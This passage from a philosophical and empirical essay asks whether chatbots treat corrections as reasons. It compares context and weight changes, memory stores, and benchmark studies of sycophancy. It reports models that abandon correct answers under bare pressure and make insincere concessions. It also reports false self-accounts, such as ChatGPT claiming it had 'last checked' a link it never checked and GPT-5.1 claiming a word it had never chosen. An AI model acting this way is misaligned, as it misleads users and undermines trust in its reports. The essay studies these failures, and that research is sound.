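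Dherin and colleagues revived the comparison in a more careful form. As a model reads a context token by token, the successive values of W + D can be written as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any series of additions can be written this way. Their better evidence is an experiment in which they fine-tuned a model on the same regression examples that it otherwise read as context. The error fell in much the same way in both cases, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. The experiment concerns regression, though, and Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, still describe the gradient-descent accounts as about "stylised models". The claim is true of some simplified systems, but so far nobody has established it for chatbots.

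In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) study a variant closer to sanctioning, in which a model's context contains its own earlier answers with a score for each. They prove that attention can combine the answers in proportion to their scores, much as REINFORCE does in training, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. If Nora had typed "−1" after "Sydney" instead of mentioning parliament, her correction would have been about as uninformative as a penalty in preference training, even though it changed only the context. A developer could also fine-tune a model on her full objection, including the reason. So a correction can come with or without a reason, whether it changes the context or the weights.

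### Moving a correction from one to the other

Even if a context has no exact equivalent in fixed weights, an approximate one may be good enough to use. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran a small Gemma model on a set of examples with and without an instruction in the context. At each layer, they computed the fixed change that best reproduced the instruction's effect, using the least-squares method from the last column of the table above. They then removed the instruction and tested the altered model.

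| Task | Accuracy with the instruction in the context | Accuracy with the instruction written into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating Spanish into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translating French into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The method can also store new facts. Mazzawi and colleagues wrote invented dictionaries into the weights, and the model recalled entries perfectly from a dictionary of four entries and with 91 per cent accuracy from one of 32. Its accuracy dropped sharply when a question was worded differently from those they had used to compute the change. Anyone who had accepted Nora's correction would apply it however the question was phrased. A correction stored by this method would last longer than one in the context, but the model would use it less flexibly.

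Context can also supply what a model would otherwise gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on a special subject often makes it worse at everything else. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this by leaving the original model unchanged and putting the fine-tuned model's answer into its context. The original model draws on the answer selectively, gaining the fine-tuned model's ability while keeping its own. In one example, it gave the answer 37 per cent of its attention when the question concerned nutrition, the subject of the fine-tuning, and 15 per cent when the question was unrelated.

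Chlon and Huang propose a common unit for the two kinds of change. They count the bits that a change saves when the model has to predict a correct answer:

bits saved = log₂(probability after the change ÷ probability before it)

In the earlier example, Nora's objection raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.40 to 0.98, which saves 1.29 bits. One training penalty raised it from the same starting point to 0.597, which saves 0.58 bits. According to Chlon and Huang, the average saving always equals the information stored about the question, plus a general improvement in the model's expectations, minus whatever the model fails to use. The general improvement explains why examples with random labels can help a model, since they still show it what an answer should look like. In 61,948 of 64,000 GPT-2 runs, their method correctly chose whether to put data in the context or fine-tune on it.

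On this measure, a change in context and a change in the weights differ only in amount, but the amount depends on whose questions one counts. If Nora and 99 other people each ask for the capital in separate conversations, her objection saves an average of 0.013 bits per person, because it helps only her. The weight update still saves 0.58 bits for each person.

### Weights that change while the model runs

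Some designs make it hard to say whether the context or the weights have changed. Dherin and colleagues cite linear attention, the simplified attention used in the regression example. Instead of storing every key and value separately, a model with linear attention can multiply each value by its key and add the result to a running grid of numbers. This grid multiplies vectors, as weights do, but changes with every token, as context does. Researchers have also built models that use test-time training, which means they take a small step of gradient descent on some of their weights as they read each piece of text.

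In a model of this sort, Nora's objection would literally change numbers that work like weights, so we wouldn't need a formula that treats the context as if it changed them. But the change would normally affect only her conversation, because the model starts each new text from the same initial values, and Sam's chatbot would go on defending "Sydney". If the company saved the altered numbers and loaded them whenever Nora returned, her objection would have a lasting effect, but only on weights that nobody else used.

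Continual learning is the more ambitious aim of training a model on new material throughout its life without losing what it could already do. The main obstacle is forgetting, and *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests that this covers more than one thing. It examined models that had been fine-tuned away from rules they had learned earlier. The models soon stopped using the rules in what they wrote, but they lost the ability to interpret the rules when these appeared in a context only after much longer fine-tuning. If facts behave like these rules, a model that has stopped saying "Sydney" may still contain most of what made it say so.

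Contexts have a similar weakness. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) analyses models that read examples of several tasks one after another. Later tasks reduce the influence of earlier ones, even though the earlier examples are still in the context. This interference is worse between similar tasks, and a longer context lessens it but doesn't remove it. The analysis is theoretical, but it suggests that a long discussion of other Australian cities could weaken Nora's correction more than a long discussion of cooking would.

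### Memory stores

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves short entries on separate topics as a user chats and can use them in later conversations. Users can read, edit or delete each entry, and an edit takes effect in every later conversation. Deleting a conversation does not delete the entries that came from it. Users can move entries to or from other companies' chatbots, so an entry can outlast a person's use of any particular model.

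OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two kinds of memory. Saved memories are details that stay until the user deletes them, though OpenAI may keep logs of deleted ones for up to 30 days. ChatGPT can also draw on past conversations, and what it takes from them may change over time. If a user switches off this second kind of memory, OpenAI schedules the information for deletion within 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option makes the chatbot less likely to bring something up but leaves the original source in place. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use remembered information to train later models if the user's settings allow it, so a remark in conversation could eventually affect a later model's weights indirectly.

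These memory systems are improving but still make mistakes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version in June 2026, describes a service that must keep memories accurate for hundreds of millions of users over several years. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and long-term accuracy from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent.

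Companies that build their own agents can share memory more widely. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores of files that several agents can use, with different permissions for each agent and an audit log. Another feature, also called dreaming, regularly reviews past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* explains that it can read up to 100 sessions and writes a new store, leaving the old one intact. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, developers can let the revisions take effect automatically or "review changes before they land". One agent's mistake can therefore change the way many other agents behave, even though the weights stay the same.

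| Where the correction is | Whose conversations it affects | How long it lasts | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context of one conversation | Only that conversation | Until the conversation ends | The user, by starting again |
| A chatbot's memory of one user | That user's | Until the user deletes it or the system revises it | Mainly the user |
| A store that several agents share | Those of every agent with access | Until a person or a scheduled review revises it | The developer |
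| The weights of a released model | Everyone's | Until the company retrains or replaces the model | The company |

The contents of these stores matter as much as how long they last. Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers is mostly facts about the user, such as their job, their projects and how they like to communicate. Willison noticed that ChatGPT's memory at one time left out the model's own replies, and he was relieved because a conversation that had gone wrong would do less harm to the next one. But the replies are the essential part for scorekeeping. A chatbot with a perfect record of Nora's preferences and no record of its own claims could not answer for anything it told her last week. Claude's separate search feature, for paying users, comes closer to what a scorekeeper needs because it finds earlier conversations and links to them.

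### Retrieving a claim and owning it

Suppose Nora comes back after a week, and her chatbot searches its records and finds that it once told her "Sydney". Leighton distinguishes retrieving a claim, as the chatbot does here, from owning it. To own its earlier reasoning, he writes, a system would have to identify that reasoning as its own, treat it as a commitment that constrains what it says later, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict by defending, revising or retracting the old claim.

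The best reply is that all three conditions concern what a speaker does with an earlier claim, not where the claim was stored in the meantime. Suppose a solicitor has completely forgotten a letter she wrote two years ago, and a client shows her a copy. She recognises her signature, sees that the advice was wrong and writes to correct it. She has plainly taken responsibility for the letter, even though she needed the copy to know about it. Likewise, if a chatbot retrieved its old answer from a database, acknowledged it as its own, noticed that it conflicted with what it was now saying and withdrew it, the use of a database would not count against its having taken responsibility.

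Leighton can reply that the solicitor feels bound by what she wrote, while the chatbot has only learned to produce the words of someone who does. That may be so, but it would be equally true if the chatbot had never needed to look anything up. His objection is then to the chatbot's relation to any of its claims, including one it made a minute ago, and doesn't depend on memory. He also says his analysis applies to present architectures and doesn't rule out a future system that meets the conditions. On that view, retrieval can be part of ownership but isn't enough for it.

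Retraining meets Leighton's conditions less well than retrieval does, because it gives the model no access to the old claim. The solicitor would be in the same position if someone had secretly corrected her legal knowledge and burned the letter. Her advice would improve, but she could not correct what she had told her client.

### The differences that matter to participation

How long a change lasts matters mainly for promises about later conversations, and depends little on whether the change is in the weights. A note that Nora prefers kilometres to miles could outlast several models, while a gradient step in a test-time training system may last only until the end of a document.

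How many people a change affects matters more than whether it is made to the context or the weights. A sanction should fall on whoever made the claim, but an ordinary weight update affects every conversation with the model, including those in which it gave the right answer. This problem comes from sharing the weights, so a memory store that a hundred agents consult has it too, while a set of weights used only by Nora would not. If her weights also changed when she objected, the division between the part that talks and the part that learns would largely disappear.

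A change in context and a change in the weights differ in how they can be reversed. Tom can win back a lost entitlement by giving Jill evidence for his claim. Something similar can happen in a conversation with a chatbot, because its defence and Nora's answer go into the same context as the objection, and each can affect what comes next. But only the company can undo a training penalty, however good an argument the chatbot offers in conversation.

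A context is much easier to restore than the weights. Chlon and Huang explain that hiding a deleted passage from later attention is not enough, because the stored vectors for the text after it already contain some of its content. Recomputing those vectors from the remaining text removes every trace of the passage. Fine-tuning offers no comparable way to remove a single correction, and the study of deleted rules suggests that further training may suppress a behaviour long before it removes whatever produces it.

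Being easy to reverse can also be a disadvantage. Nora can open her chatbot's memory, change "Canberra" back to "Sydney", and begin a new conversation in which the chatbot relies on the false entry. She need not give a reason, and the chatbot has no chance to object. If Jill could rewrite Tom's memories in this way, people would hesitate to call what followed a conversation between equals. A chatbot would have a better claim to be a participant with a shared record that either side could challenge, and that neither could secretly change, than with weights that changed after every click.

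## Whether deployed models treat correction as a reason

A participant in discursive practice should withdraw a claim when given a good reason to doubt it, and keep it when the challenge is poor. Nora's chatbot gave up "Sydney" when she pointed out that parliament meets in Canberra, but this counts in its favour only if it would have kept "Canberra" had she insisted, without evidence, that the capital was Melbourne. Researchers have tested how far released models meet this standard within single conversations, so Leighton's point that a correction is lost in the next conversation doesn't affect the tests.

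### A measure of revision

A simple measure is the rate at which a model revises its answers after valid corrections minus the rate after invalid ones. A model that revises its answers after 90 per cent of valid corrections and 50 per cent of invalid ones scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. A model that always revises its answers scores 0, as does one that never revises them.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) introduced a version of this measure, called correction selectivity, and 600 multiple-choice questions for testing it. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) applied the measure to ten models. After a model's first answer, the next message suggested a wrong option if the answer was right and the right option if it was wrong. The table gives the scores for seven of the models in percentage points.

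| Model | Wrong answers corrected after a right suggestion | Right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 19.4% | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 4.7% | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.6% | 3.9% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.8% | 49.9% | −14.1 |

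SmolLM3 adopted whatever option the message suggested, so it is a real example of the model that always yields. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku have similar scores, but Haiku accepted nearly every correction and abandoned almost half of its right answers, while Gemini seldom abandoned a right answer and accepted fewer corrections. Anyone using the measure should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

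A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The messages contained a suggested option but no argument for it, so a model that accepts "Canberra" and rejects "Melbourne" must be relying on what its weights already encode about Australia, which is sensible but is not a response to a reason from the user. The two rates also come from different questions, since right suggestions follow wrong answers and wrong suggestions follow right ones. Suppose a model adopts every suggestion when it is unsure and none when it is sure, and it is unsure about 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. It will score 0.60 without assessing whether any suggestion is true.

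### Yielding to pressure

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged the answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions in mathematics and medicine. The challenges ranged from simple contradiction to rebuttals with citations. The models gave way in 58 per cent of cases, all of which the study counted as sycophancy. But the model changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52 per cent of all cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.66 per cent. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) objects that this count confuses justified revisions with capitulation. Scorekeeping requires participants to make justified revisions.

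The revision measure is the share of wrong first answers that the models corrected minus the share of right ones they abandoned. The figures of 43.52 per cent corrected and 14.66 per cent abandoned are shares of all cases, so the measure also depends on how many first answers were wrong. If half were wrong, the models corrected 87 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned 29 per cent of their right ones, for a score of 0.58. If 70 per cent were wrong, the rates are 62 and 49 per cent and the score is 0.13.

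Later models resist false authority much better than earlier ones. *PARROT* (2025) presented 22 models with false answers that a supposed authority endorsed. GPT-4 followed the authority in 80 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 in 4 per cent.

Some models give up correct answers when a user simply says that they are wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was told its answers to chemistry problems were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its correct answers and corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong ones. The paper concludes that the model treats such feedback as an instruction to change its answer. The 6 per cent understates the model's willingness to revise, because a model told only that its answer is wrong still has to find the right one. That difficulty does not explain why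 it abandoned correct answers.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in use in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another language model played a user who sent each model five messages and adapted to the replies. In one illustration, a team lead whose colleague has missed a deadline wants the chatbot to agree that the delay was deliberate. The chatbot should keep saying that nobody has shown this if she only insists, but change its view if she produces a message in which the colleague admits it.

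The eight models abandoned a supported position under pressure alone in 33 per cent of conversations on average, with a range from 14 to 46 per cent, according to a judging model. The judging model recorded no failures to update when the user supplied good evidence, although at least 54 of the scenarios were designed to test this. This suggests that current models readily accept good reasons but have more trouble refusing bad ones. The 33 per cent is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also made two candidates for each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed on only one, they kept that one.

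When the researchers added an instruction to put accuracy first, the average rate of yielding fell from 33 to 5 per cent, though the models also responded more coldly to upset users. The models could evidently have held their position in most of these conversations, so their earlier concessions look more like politeness than changes of mind. People also concede points insincerely to avoid conflict, but a scorekeeper who learns that someone does this will give their concessions less weight.

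### Longer conversations

Of the sycophancy failures that Pulipaka and colleagues' judge cited, 94 per cent came after the model's first reply, so a one-message test would have missed them.

A model can also lose track of a conversation in which nobody disagrees with it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions, such as mathematical word problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. The first piece gave the general aim, for instance to find out how long a job will take, and each later piece added one condition. The models did worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. Each piece is something the user has asserted, so a scorekeeper has to combine it with everything already on the list. A model that handles a single objection well may therefore still be a poor scorekeeper over a long conversation.

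### Evidence and insistence

A test of whether a model responds to reasons has to separate evidence from insistence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the researchers gave the model a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as something the user thought.

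| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by a reference note | Wrong answers corrected by the same note from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

When the reference notes are used as the valid corrections, the revision measure is about −0.10 for both Llama models, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.37 for Qwen3. The negative values mean that the Llama models were more likely to give up a right answer for no reason than a wrong one for a good reason.

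All four models gave the note less weight when it came from the user, which is defensible because a listener may trust a reference work more than a stranger's memory. By the same reasoning, a stranger's unsupported opinion should count least. Yet on a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 abandoned 91 per cent of its right answers because the user suggested another, and corrected only 56 per cent of its wrong ones when the user offered evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was weighing reasons.

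### Confidence and change of mind

A model that gives way too easily may still be responding to reasons, only too strongly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly models respond. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two latitudes for a city. They read its confidence in each option from its logits, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how often that model was right. Gemma then answered again. In half of the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the others they replaced that answer with "xx".

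Bayes' rule gives the correct response to such advice. Suppose Gemma is 80 per cent confident in its answer, and an adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time chooses the other option. Its confidence should fall to

(0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.63

so it should keep its answer. But when Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, a shift of that size would reduce its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch. Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, about 1.1 times what Bayes' rule allows.

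Gemma switched answers more often when the adviser was more accurate, as one would expect of something that responds to reasons. But it also switched when the advice gave it no reason to. When there are two options, an adviser that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma usually followed such an adviser if its own confidence was below 77 per cent and it could not see its first answer.

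When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its first answer in 85 per cent of cases if that answer was hidden and in 39 per cent if it was visible. Gemma was not merely copying the answer it saw. In a further experiment, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and showed the model a wrong answer as its own, and it changed that answer about three-quarters of the time.

This behaviour partly fits a participant in discursive practice. In Brandom's account, a speaker is by default entitled to a claim until someone challenges it, and Gemma never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. However, seeing its answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points. This doesn't fit, because having made a claim is a reason to defend or withdraw it, not evidence that the claim is true.

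### Whether a model keeps to what it has said

A speaker also has to keep her claims consistent when nobody objects to them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2023) illustrates a difficulty with this using the game of twenty questions. A human host thinks of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of something, but it does not settle on an object at the start. Every object that fits its answers remains possible until it names one.

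*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how to test this. An experimenter tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number. The temperature setting determines how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. If the temperature is zero until the experimenter asks for the number, the model is in the same state in every game up to that point. If the experimenter then raises the temperature and the model names 7 in one game and 4 in another, the difference cannot come from a secret choice, because the games were identical until the final answer.

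*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses probabilities instead. In some games the experimenter asks "Is it 1?", in others "Is it 2?", and so on up to 10. If the host has chosen a number and answers honestly, the probabilities of a "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. A model that has chosen nothing will usually say "no", since any single guess is probably wrong. If it says "yes" to each question 2 per cent of the time, the total is 0.2.

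Models sometimes admit that they never chose the word they claimed to have in mind. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 told a user that it was thinking of a five-letter word and that the word had no "A". When the user asked it to be completely honest, it replied that there was no word and that its claim "was role-play, not an actual stored state". It withdrew a false claim when challenged, as a participant in discursive practice should, although the user had to ask.

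*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports games in which ChatGPT Voice held a secret five-digit number and scored the user's guesses. At first, its answers narrowed the possibilities as an honest host's would. In one game, the possible numbers fell from 1,272 to 159, 20, 5 and 2, but the next answer ruled out both remaining numbers. At the end, ChatGPT said it had forgotten the number. In another game, its first six answers fitted only 73685, but when the researchers guessed that number, ChatGPT said only two digits were right.

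These failures are less serious for ordinary claims than they may seem. Scorekeepers record what a speaker says rather than what she has in mind. If a host never chose a number but her answers always fitted some number, the only commitment she would have broken is her claim to have chosen one. ChatGPT's contradictions are worse because its public answers conflict with one another. But a host with no number in mind could avoid such contradictions only by checking each guess against all her earlier answers, which few people could do in their heads. Nora's chatbot has no such difficulty with "Sydney", because the claim itself is in the context.

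As an engineering solution, Shanahan's paper suggested that a chatbot could record the object in an internal monologue hidden from the user. Researchers also found a plan inside Claude to end a line on "rabbit", which indicates that a model can sometimes hold a choice before writing it down.

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad examines commitments in an argument by asking Claude Sonnet, in November 2025, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban, partly because such companions offer "genuine comfort" to lonely people. Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that the companions worsen users' mental health. Claude replied that this "would create significant tension with my earlier claims" and that bans would become easier to defend, but it never said that its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude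 described how someone ought to revise a view without revising its own.

The conclusion is too harsh, at least for this exchange. Muhammad named no studies, and a careful speaker might answer "if the data showed that" until she had seen them. In the experiments on pressure, a model that dropped its position because a user reported unnamed evidence could have counted as sycophantic. Muhammad concedes that the test is narrow and the standard strict, and says the problem is using caution to avoid taking a position, rather than caution itself. One would have to show Claude real studies and see whether it then withdrew the claim to tell which it was doing.

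### How users hold chatbots to account

Experimenters choose their objections in advance, but users object because they want something. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a thesis at Radboud University, identified 24 recorded conversations in which users pursued a chatbot's mistake over several messages, and analysed excerpts from six of them closely. Erdal found four ways in which users held the chatbot to account:

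- They contradicted it from their own knowledge.
- They tested it with questions to which they already knew the answer.
- They put an explanation to it, for example by asking whether it had hallucinated or deceived them.
- They complained to it directly.

The thesis takes its title from one of the complaints. A user wanted the support page for an Acer laptop, and ChatGPT kept apologising and giving new links that didn't work. When the user complained about the false information, ChatGPT suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked". This was also false, because it had never checked.

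The more a user treats the chatbot as answerable, the more it replies like an answerable person, a pattern Erdal calls performative accountability. Erdal thinks such replies are bound to mislead, because a language model has no motives and no memory of why it produced an earlier answer.

This goes further than the evidence requires. An explanation of how someone came to make a mistake is different from a reason for or against what they said. Tom may have no idea why he believed that Sydney was the capital, and may invent a story about a school atlas, but he can still see that Jill's evidence refutes him. ChatGPT's remark about the link was a false explanation of its error. Its more serious failure was to give the user one bad link after another, each time apologising and withdrawing a claim, then making another with no better support. Because Erdal looked for conversations that had gone wrong,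 the thesis can't show how often this happens. It does show that users keep score on chatbots unprompted, even when they call the chatbot a robot, as the person who complained did.

### Whether yielding only reflects training

A sceptic can accept every favourable result above and still object that developers trained the models to take correction. If raters preferred answers that conceded gracefully, a chatbot that concedes to Nora may be repeating what was rewarded in training, whatever she has said. GPT-4o's flattery showed that rewards can have this sort of influence.

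However, the tendency to yield appears before reward training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used the method of *SycEval* to measure how often three open models abandoned correct answers under pushback at each stage of training.

| Model | After pretraining | After training on curated examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
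| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The models yielded most when they had only learned to continue text, and preference training then lowered the rate in two of the three. Other kinds of sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's opinions, mostly increased after pretraining, but preference training was usually not the main cause. Many of the curated examples were written by other language models that had already been through preference training, which leaves a gap in this evidence. In the study of chemistry problems, by contrast, telling the model that it was wrong did the most damage after preference training. Rewards don't seem to create the habit of yielding, though they can strengthen or weaken it.

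If the sceptic extends the objection to every kind of training, it applies to people too. Parents praise a child for admitting that a dolphin is not a fish and scold her for sulking about it, but nobody concludes that when she accepts a correction as an adult, she is only repeating what once pleased them. Some people, however, do learn merely to give way. A shop may train its assistants to agree with every customer, and when one of them says "You're quite right, sir", nobody supposes that he has been persuaded. Both the woman and the assistant owe their habits to training, but she concedes because the objection is good, while he concedes because a customer has made it.

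Some existing results help show which of them a model resembles. Nee and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B abandoned right answers 36.5 percentage points more often when the user cited an authority than when the user merely expressed doubt. For Qwen3 4B, citing an authority made no detectable difference. In this respect Gemma is more like the shop assistant. It would count in a model's favour if its revisions depended on the strength of the evidence and not on the confidence or standing of the person presenting it.

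Retraining offers another test of whether a model distinguishes reasons from pressure. If it does, developers should be able to train it to resist pressure without making it less responsive to reasons. Ma and colleagues tried this, with mixed results. On the fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced yielding by 33 points but also reduced its use of evidence by about 50. On questions about obscure people and things, similar training reduced yielding by 42 points and improved its use of evidence by about 10. They also found that many of the same parts of the network drive both revision under pressure and revision in response to evidence. That overlap alone proves little, since anyone who answers an objection, good or bad, first has to understand it.

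The multiple-choice tests do not measure whether a model also gives up claims that depended on the one it withdrew. Suppose Nora's chatbot has told her that the capital is Sydney, that she should fly there to see parliament and that the city has a famous opera house. When she objects, it should change its advice about the flight but keep its claim about the opera house. An experimenter could measure the share of dependent claims a model gives up and subtract the share of independent claims it gives up. A model that dropped 80 per cent of the dependent claims and 10 per cent of the independent ones would score 0.70. A model that had only learned to apologise would score close to 0, because it would either keep both kinds of claim or drop both.

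The sceptic's reading would be hardest to defend if a model did well on unfamiliar material. An experimenter could invent a game, explain its rules and challenge the model's rulings with valid and invalid objections, all worded equally politely. Training could not have rewarded any particular answer, so the model would have to work out from the rules which objections were good. If it succeeded, the sceptic could still say that training had taught it to follow arguments in general, but schools try to teach children to do this too.
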